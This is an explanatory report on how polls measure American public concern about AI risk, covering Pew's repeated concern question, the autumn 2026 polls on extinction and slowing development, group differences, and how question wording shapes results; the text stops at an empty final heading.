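# Measuring how much the public cares about AI risk, compared with online discussion of it

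## What it means for the public to care about AI risk

Public concern about AI risk is how much ordinary people know about the harms AI might cause, worry about them and want something done about them. The public here means everyone except the researchers, executives and officials who deal with AI for a living. Researchers study this concern mainly through polls, and most of the evidence is American.

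People can be concerned about AI risk without considering it the country's top problem. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same month, 1% of adults in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series named the advancement of computers or technology, the answer category nearest to AI, as the country's top problem.

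Both results can be right, because the two pollsters asked different kinds of question. Quinnipiac's was prompted, meaning that it mentioned AI or its risks before the respondent did. Gallup's most important problem question is unprompted, so respondents answer in their own words without the interviewer having mentioned AI. Someone can be sincerely worried about AI when an interviewer raises it and still say "inflation" when asked what is wrong with the country. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue is on people's minds and weighs in their judgements, as distinct from which side of it they take. Gallup's question measures salience, which Quinnipiac's mostly does not.

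### Awareness, concern, priority and action

"Caring" about a risk can mean having heard of it, worrying about it when asked, ranking it above other problems, or doing something about it, and each of these requires a different kind of evidence.

Awareness means having heard of the risk. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 19% of the voters it surveyed were not familiar with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend. Accurate knowledge is a stricter test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under half of Americans could correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could correctly judge its ability to resist being shut down.

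Concern means telling a pollster that one is worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a typical measure from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

Priority means ranking the risk above other problems, and fewer people do that. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI on it. Most of the 6% must therefore have had some other harm, or no harm at all, in mind.

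Acting on concern about AI risk means spending time or money on it, or voting because of it. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small example, a few people holding up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Survey questions about future voting are weaker evidence, since people can answer them without doing anything. Toscano and Stone asked people whether a candidate's stance on AI would change their vote, and advised readers to take the replies "with a grain of salt".

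These measures need not rise together. Far more Americans worry about AI threatening human survival than can say correctly whether it can resist being switched off, so concern can be more widespread than knowledge. Concern can also stay high for years without leading to action.

### The harms that "AI risk" covers

Pollsters use "AI risk", or just "AI", for a wide range of harms. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on reasoning, distinguished 16 concerns in an October 2025 study. Six come up most often in polling: job loss, deliberate misuse, harm to children, the power use and environmental impact of data centres, loss of human control, and extinction.

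Job loss seems to be the most common fear about AI. Newcomer, a newsletter on the technology business, reviewed 13 polls in spring 2026 and found it the biggest fear "hands down". But people can expect AI to reduce jobs without worrying about their own. In the Pew survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, while Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. An earlier research review, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, also found that people tend to expect AI to raise unemployment, while most in North America and Europe do not expect it to replace them. Some people picture job loss in specific terms, such as a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think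 artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, who imagined self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Toscano and Stone found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) listed higher electricity rates and environmental damage among the public's complaints. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold this view about what government should do without expecting any loss of control.

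People who are concerned about one of these harms may not be concerned about another. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey about technology in general, asked the same people about several harms on the same scale. It found that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 79% about children's development and 41% about technology ending the human race. Josh Marshall, who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, made a related point in its article *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. He called data centres and extinction "two distinct channels of opposition" rather than two signs of one dislike.

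Respondents may also interpret "AI" differently. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* analyzed two large polls that disagreed and traced the disagreement to this difference. Some people think of the tool they use themselves, while others think of AI's effect on society, and net opinion reversed sharply between these two interpretations.

### How a poll stands in for a country

Every figure above comes from a sample. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its standing panel this way. To keep people without internet access in the panel, Pew gave them tablets and data plans for years. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 198* (2026), interviewers reached some of the 5,166 respondents by telephone instead.

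Some pollsters, such as YouGov, pick respondents from an opt-in panel, which is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys online. This is faster and cheaper than sampling the public at random, but nobody knows what chance a given person had of ending up in the pool, and people who volunteer for surveys may differ from those who don't.

Both kinds of pollster then weight their samples, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If 60% of adults but only 45% of respondents have no college degree, the pollster counts each respondent without a degree as 60/45, or about 1.33 people, and each graduate as 40/55, or about 0.73. Gallup weights its samples on party identification and population density, among other traits. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who already think about AI are more likely to join an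 online panel, matching the panel to the population on education and age will not necessarily remove this bias.

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or roughly plus or minus 3 points. Published margins are often wider because weighting makes a sample less precise. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) had 1,036 respondents and a published margin of 4.1 points, compared with 3.0 from the formula. A simple random sample of about 570 people would have the same precision.

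For a share of 1% in a sample of 1,000, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.6 points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between 73% and 1%, though it could easily explain a change from 0.5% to 1%. The margin also does not account for leading questions or a skewed panel. Gallup warns in its methods notes that question wording can introduce error or bias.

### Broad, shallow, elite or manufactured

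People who have looked at these polls disagree about how to interpret them. Marshall thinks concern is broad. He wrote of an "almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI" after a Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI causing human extinction, with little difference between the parties. Toscano and Stone, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, agree. When they offered voters four descriptions of AI's future, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". About half of the 71% they report as negative therefore chose the milder word, "concerning". Their institute also campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, so it has a stake in the answer.

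Jain's poll supports the view that concern is shallow. He argues that voters see alarming possibilities in the abstract, but that the danger stays theoretical to them until they see it affect their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, argues that this matters politically because the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks AI low compared with other issues, and elites and institutions shape policy on low-salience issues more than any popular mandate does.

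"Outside the tech bubble, Americans really don't care about AI yet," the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall wrote in May 2026, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) reprinted. He cited a survey by the pollster David Shor in which AI came 29th among the issues that mattered to Americans. Hall accepted that people give negative answers about AI, but pointed out that they have done the same about social media for ten years without meaningful political action following. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, made a milder claim to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. She said that much of the debate about AI happens "in elite circles", so researchers have to ask the general public separately.

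In Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, Marshall argued that television and the big news publications made anything beyond general caution about AI look backward, while most Americans disliked AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, describes a populist view that AI itself is "an elite political project". Hall and Marshall can both be right, because Hall's claim is about who gives AI much attention and Marshall's is about who likes it. People in technology and the media may talk about AI far more than everyone else and also think better of it.

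Another objection is that pollsters create the concern through the way they ask questions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, made this case against Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in *Polling as Propaganda*. One Blue Rose question asked people to choose between help for American workers and incentives that would let technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF argued that most people given that choice will pick the workers, whatever they think about AI policy. It also complained that the firm emphasised the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The same survey found the public almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

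The criticism of that question seems fair, but it doesn't explain all the concern about AI. Pew asked people to choose between concern and excitement, without presenting anyone as a villain, and half the country still chose concern. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as they could, and several of their respondents complained of a bias in favour of the AI industry. ITIF itself acknowledges that the underlying anxieties are real.

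### Non-attitudes and issue publics

Much of this dispute depends on an argument that the American political scientist Philip Converse made in a 1964 essay on the belief systems of the mass public. Converse argued that many survey answers are what researchers now call non-attitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people who had no opinion before the interviewer asked.

His evidence came from a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65 people in 100 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 expected if everyone answered at random. That result would occur if 30 people in 100 held a settled view and the other 70 answered at random each time. The 30 would always match their earlier answer, and about 35 of the others would match theirs by chance, which makes 65.

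Converse tested this mixture on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers in the second interview should have predicted their answers in the third better than those from the first did. Both predicted them equally well, as we would expect if some people never change their answers and everyone else guesses, because a guess from two years earlier is no more informative than one from four years earlier. The mixture fit this question almost perfectly and the others less well, so for those Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

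Converse found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. The questions worked for people who already cared, so bad wording alone does not easily explain the unstable answers. He called such a group an issue public, the minority who follow a given issue closely. The smallest of the eight he sketched included less than 20% of the electorate, and none included a clear majority. Their membership overlapped only loosely, so one person might follow racial policy while a neighbour followed foreign aid. Converse thought that the political effects of a controversy, such as letters to the editor and changed votes, came only from its issue public. *Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) counts non-attitudes among five productive lines of research that grew out of Converse's essay.

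Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on whether AI might threaten human survival, suspiciously few for a subject that many people have barely considered. Some of the 73% who expressed concern were probably voicing non-attitudes. But random guessing alone could not have produced that figure, because the question had two answers on the worried side and two on the other, so guesses would split evenly. If 40 respondents in 100 had guessed, 20 of them would have landed on the worried side, and 53 of the remaining 60 would have had to be worried to bring the total to 73. Random guessing would therefore have hidden some of the concern among people with real views. Non-attitudes could have inflated the result only if they leaned toward worry, perhaps because the question names a danger and people find it natural to agree that a danger is worrying. Experiments that vary the wording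 can test for that. Interviewing the same people again, as Converse's study did, would show how many of the answers last.

In Converse's terms, the elite claim is that AI's issue public is small and unusual. The 6% who place AI among their top two issues are a rough guide to its size. Converse also described how issue publics can grow. In 1960, voters learned very quickly that John F. Kennedy was Catholic, which affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics because the link between candidate and religion was so simple. More complicated links, such as those between social class and party policy, never reached those voters. Hall expects the job market to provide a simple link for AI. He predicted a real populist backlash once unemployment moves by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it.

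## What people say when asked directly about AI risk, and which groups say it

Most poll questions about AI are prompted, and pollsters ask most of them only once. A single result can't show whether an opinion lasts, which is why Converse needed answers to the same questions over four years. The nearest equivalent for AI is a question that the Pew Research Center has asked six times since 2021.

### Pew's repeated question

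Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Some respondents see "more excited" first and others see "more concerned" first, so that the order doesn't favor either answer (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the latest round, on 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults answered, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited, using figures from McClain and Park.

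| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the total went from 38% to 52%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so many people first heard of it or tried it between the two surveys. A change in wording doesn't explain the jump, because both surveys used the same wording. Pew's 2021 question had opened with a short description of AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but the total moved by one point when Pew dropped that description.

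Since 2023 the overall share of people who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasize the rise among the young and pass over the fall among the middle-aged. Each age group is only a fraction of the sample, so any one figure could be several points off. Still, concern in the 50–64 group fell in three surveys in a row, which is hard to attribute to chance. In 2024 the share who were mainly concerned was 20 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest, and by 2026 the difference was 4 points.

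These movements also help show whether the answers are non-attitudes. Random guessing would produce a steady total too, but it would not make one age group's figure rise for two years while another's fell. At least some respondents must have been reacting to something.

Other pollsters found a rise in concern over the past year that Pew did not. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023 (40%). The share rose most among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. In September, 53% did.

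Part of the difference may come from the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in Pew's survey. Someone can grow more worried and still choose it. The share of adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, and from 25% to 11% among adults under 30. This suggests that opinion has worsened more than the change in the concerned share implies.

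### The polls of autumn 2026

Unlike Pew's question, six polls between mid-September and early October 2026 mentioned danger from AI or asked what the country should do about it. They came just after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic quit, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, according to Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ran online from 17 to 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). People tend to overstate how much news they follow, but even if the true figure is much lower, it would include many people outside the technology industry.

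Four of the six polls asked about AI escaping control or harming humanity, each in its own words:

- Politico polled more than 2,000 adults. The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of extinction included 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, while 22% thought the risk very small or nil.
- Quinnipiac University Poll breaks its 73% down into 38% who were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.
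- Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October, and 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. The figure appears in a Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).
- CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports. The same poll found optimism about scientific advances in AI.

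Four separate polls with four different questions all found a majority, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the result. The polls don't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and a person can be very concerned about something they think has a 5% chance of happening. Politico asked about the chances, but people can interpret "moderate" very differently. Jain reported that when The Argument asked voters in May and June whether extinction because of AI was likely, only 27% thought so. Some of the gap between that figure and Politico's 63% may reflect the events of the summer, but much of it probably exists because people agree less readily that something is "likely" than that it has "at least a moderate chance".

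The 17% who were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity are harder to interpret, because that is a large share when so few people rank AI among their top issues. Some of Politico's respondents may have picked the strongest answer to show alarm, not to make a forecast.

Voters agree more widely that AI threatens jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The question was about threats to workers, so the result doesn't mean that voters care more about AI than about immigration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI is an important consideration but is not, and should not be, the issue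 most Americans care about most.

People are less sure about what AI is doing now. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the remaining half were unsure or did not answer. The 39% was up from 36% in August and was the highest since the question was first asked in March (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Only about 2% did not answer Quinnipiac's question about human survival, probably because people need no knowledge to say whether they are concerned, but have to weigh good against bad to judge AI's overall effect.

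#### Too fast, but slow down or stop?

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development on 24–28 September. They interviewed people from NORC's probability panel online and by telephone, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

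The view that AI is advancing too fast seems to predate the September news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held it in a February survey. Another 16% were not sure, whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of the three speeds. In May, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found 71% choosing "too fast". The gap between YouGov's 71% and the low-sixties figures from Pew and AP-NORC is large enough that the pollsters' samples or answer options must differ in some way that matters, but all three found a majority.

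Fewer people support halting AI development than slowing it, and support for a halt depends on what else people can choose. Politico found that 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Presumably, many who chose slowing down might have backed a pause if they hadn't had a more moderate option. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and about a third took neither side.

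Pollsters also asked people to weigh safety against leading in AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% put innovation first. When Reuters/Ipsos gave the alternative as keeping a lead over other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead. Mentioning other countries seems to draw a few more people away from safety. Both majorities are large partly because "safety" is an easy word to favour and respondents give up nothing by choosing it. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll who backed independent safety standards are better evidence, because the question mentioned slower development as a drawback, and only 9% objected.

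Distrust of the companies may explain some of this. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% did not have much. But only 26% in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt.

### How strongly people worry

Quinnipiac's March survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, but more were "somewhat concerned" (42%) than "very concerned" (38%). Questions that offer more mild answer options make the public appear less concerned.

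Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, runs a survey of American adults called Pulse. In the second wave, from February to April 2025, it asked about 5,600 people how much they worried about the impact AI might have on their lives and on society. It weighted the responses by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. The most common answer was "only a little bit", at 37%, while 19% answered "not at all". Another 29% worried "a fair amount", and about 15% worried more than that.

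Pulse's figures go back to 2023 because Rethink Priorities ran two earlier surveys, in April and June of that year. Pulse measures change with the probability of superiority, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adult from the 2025 survey reports more worry than one from an earlier survey. Ties are split evenly, so 0.5 would mean no change. The probability was 0.59 against April 2023, 0.57 against June 2023, and 0.51 against the summer of 2024. Worry therefore grew modestly over two years, but barely at all after the summer of 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of adults who worried "only a little bit" fell from 41% to 37%, and the share who worried a "fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%.

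Rethink Priorities describes the 0.57 and 0.59 as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The data don't support this, because comparing two cross-sections of the public does not show how individuals changed.

The finding that 56% barely worry is compatible with the finding that 80% are concerned, because the same person could easily and honestly answer both "somewhat concerned" and "worry only a little bit." The Pulse question probably comes closer to measuring salience, although it still brings up AI before respondents do.

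The Pulse result is also old. The organisation suspected that worry was levelling off but left the question to a third wave, and said a major AI-related event could change the level of worry. Its fieldwork ended before the rise that Gallup and Quinnipiac measured between 2025 and 2026, and well before the warnings of September 2026. The share who barely worry may well be smaller today, so the 56% is better used as evidence of how much milder people's answers are on a finer scale.

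In Pulse, about 2,800 respondents also rated statements about AI from −3 to +3. A statement about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, a statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and a call to speed AI up averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one of the worried statements tended to agree with the others, and Rethink Priorities suspects that people broadly tend to worry about many AI risks at once. Most of the public doesn't appear to see a conflict between concern about extinction and concern about present-day harms, although specialists who campaign on these issues have often treated each other as rivals.

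### Does concern belong to an online elite?

According to most of the evidence, worry about AI in general falls as education, income and use of the technology rise. We would expect the opposite if the worry came mainly from highly educated, well-paid people who spend their days online.

The clearest differences are by income. Pulse found more worry among people in lower-income households. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 randomly selected registered voters in April 2026 and found that 54% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavourably. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), a year earlier, that people with higher incomes tended to see AI as a benefit and others as a threat. He thought people were "drawing lines based on trust, lived experience,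 and who stands to gain or lose".

Groups within a poll are small, so their figures are rough. If 300 of the voters in the Fox poll were women without a degree, the margin of error on their 60% would be nearly 6 points, assuming a simple random sample. The pattern is believable mainly because three pollsters found it with different samples and questions.

In Pulse, women worried more than men and agreed more with statements about risk. The difference extends to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, which 43% of male voters and 31% of female voters were comfortable with in a June 2026 Fox News poll. Men are well represented among the people who build AI and talk about it professionally, so this result is also some evidence against the idea that concern spreads outward from that group. Pulse's findings on race are unclear, because its summary reports more worry among white adults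 but its detailed discussion reports more among non-white adults.

#### People who use AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February–March 2026 about how often they used AI and what effect they expected it to have on the country over ten years. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 34% of heavy users, those who answered "almost every day" or "many times", expected a negative effect, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. The 13-point gap between heavy and light users is much larger than chance would produce in groups of more than 500. Some of the gap must come from people who dislike AI avoiding it, so the figures don't show that using AI makes people less worried.

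In YouGov's April 2023 poll, by contrast, frequent AI users were more worried than others about extinction from AI. Both results could be true, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may expect AI to do the country good overall and also find it easier to take the idea of a far more capable system seriously.

In Annenberg's figures for February and March, 43% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 31% of those 65 and over. Yet concern has grown fastest among under-30s in the Pew and Gallup surveys. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found younger adults slightly less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason. The next month, Pew found that 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier and about the same as people aged 30 to 64. Gallup found that familiarity and negative views had risen together in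 every age group, so familiarity no longer seems to reassure younger adults, if it ever did.

Young adults may be using AI less often. Between Annenberg's winter and summer surveys, the share of under-30s who used it almost every day dropped from 25% to 14%. Each survey included a little over 200 people of that age, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Polls taken at different times differ on whether older or younger people are more worried. Pulse in early 2025 found that people over 65 were the most likely to agree with statements about risk. An Economist/YouGov poll from late May and early June 2026 found that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults (YouGov, 2026). By late September, AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older, as Fortune reported. Part of the difference is probably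 a real change in opinion, since young people's views shifted quickly in Pew's series, but the polls also asked different questions.

#### Democrats and Republicans

The parties barely differ on Pew's question. In 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. In earlier years, Republicans were the more concerned party. The parties differ much more on other questions.

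| Question and poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity (Politico, September 2026; Harris and Trump voters) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Want stricter AI regulation (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) | 80 | 61 | 19 |
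| AI developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Limit the building of data centres (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) | 69 | 43 | 26 |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on questions that touch on President Trump's positions, such as his support for data centres and his opposition to slowing AI down. They differ least on questions that are only about how people feel. YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question about the pace of AI four months apart. If both polls are right, Republicans became less likely to say AI is moving too fast, while Democrats became more likely to. Voters may have been following their leaders, but some of the change could come from differences in how the two pollsters sample the public.

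Most Republicans are worried even on the questions that divide the parties, except on data centres. Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In Politico's poll, the 17% who were almost certain of the danger came equally from Harris and Trump voters.

#### General dislike and fear of extinction

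Most of the figures on income, education and AI use come from questions about AI as a whole. A low-wage voter might dislike AI because of job losses without ever having thought about extinction, so the elite claim could be wrong about AI in general but right about extinction. The Pulse results are some evidence against this possibility, since people who worried about AI also tended to agree that it poses significant danger, and lower-income adults worried more. The YouGov result on frequent users is some evidence for it. Splits by education and income on the extinction question would be stronger evidence than either.

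### Experts and people in other countries

AI experts in the United States were less worried about AI than the public in 2024. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the country who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, and asked 5,410 adults from the general public the same questions. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% of the public. The experts were also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39%, compared with 64% of the public).

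Men and women also differed among the experts, with about 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public more worried that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

People who write AI conference papers are experts on AI but not necessarily on its dangers, so the survey doesn't show what AI safety specialists think. Pew also finished its interviews in October 2024, almost two years before leaders of AI companies began publicly calling for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist whom Reuters quoted in September 2026, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade above 10%. A new survey might find experts considerably more worried, but nothing in the old one suggests that the public's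 concern came from them.

Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In many of these countries, people who were online almost constantly were more excited about AI than those who used the internet less.

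## How question wording, order and answer options change the results

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and 4% picked AI. Public opinion can't have moved that far in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the questions.

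### How a question shapes its answers

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied how the form of a question changes survey results by running experiments inside national surveys, which they collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave randomly chosen parts of a sample different versions of the same question, so any difference in the answers larger than sampling error had to come from the question.

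In one experiment on how readily people agree with statements, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Other respondents saw the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. The two figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with either statement. Agree-or-disagree questions about AI have the same weakness. In 2018, GovAI found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, a statement that gives people little reason to disagree.

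Earlier questions also affect answers. In 1980, 55% of Americans thought the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries when that question came first. The figure was 75% when interviewers first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. People who had just said American reporters should be admitted found it harder to refuse Communist reporters the same right.

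The answer options also change the results. Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that almost nobody had heard of, and around 30% of respondents still gave an opinion. That fell to around 10% when the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an option. GovAI let people answer "I don't know", and about a quarter did so when asked whether AI would create or destroy jobs. Almost everyone answered Quinnipiac's question about human survival, but some would probably have chosen "not sure" if they had heard it as an option. Schuman and Presser also found that a middle option usually draws people from both sides in proportion to each side's size, so the balance among those who still take a side changes little.

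The number of steps on the scale can matter as much as the middle option. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts of both. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% equal amounts. Its scale had more steps, so people with a slight leaning could report it. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile.

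Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. It therefore asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72% answered a little or not at all. YouGov had found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but its question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely, and 9% did for the next 10 years.

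In a June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities let people give their own percentage for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The average was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. Accurate reports of the same survey can therefore give very different impressions of how likely people think extinction is, depending on which figure they quote.

The political scientist John Zaller offered a general explanation for these effects in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. Instead, they hold a mix of often conflicting "considerations", meaning reasons that might push them towards one side. When an interviewer asks a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind at that moment. The wording, the previous question and the morning's news all affect which considerations come to mind.

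A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose someone has ten thoughts about AI, six worrying and four hopeful, and answers a question according to the majority of three that come to mind at random. At least two of the three are worrying in 80 of the 120 combinations, so this person gives a worried answer 67% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions a danger, which supplies one worrying thought, and the other two still come at random from the original ten. Only one of those two needs to be worrying, so the chance of a worried answer rises to 87%, although the person's views haven't changed.

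Converse took unstable answers as a sign that many people had no opinion. Zaller argued that the same instability can come from people who have several real and conflicting thoughts about a subject. On his account, worry about AI can be real even if the wording of a question changes how many people report it, and a single percentage is one of several results the same people could have given.

### YouGov's redesigned poll

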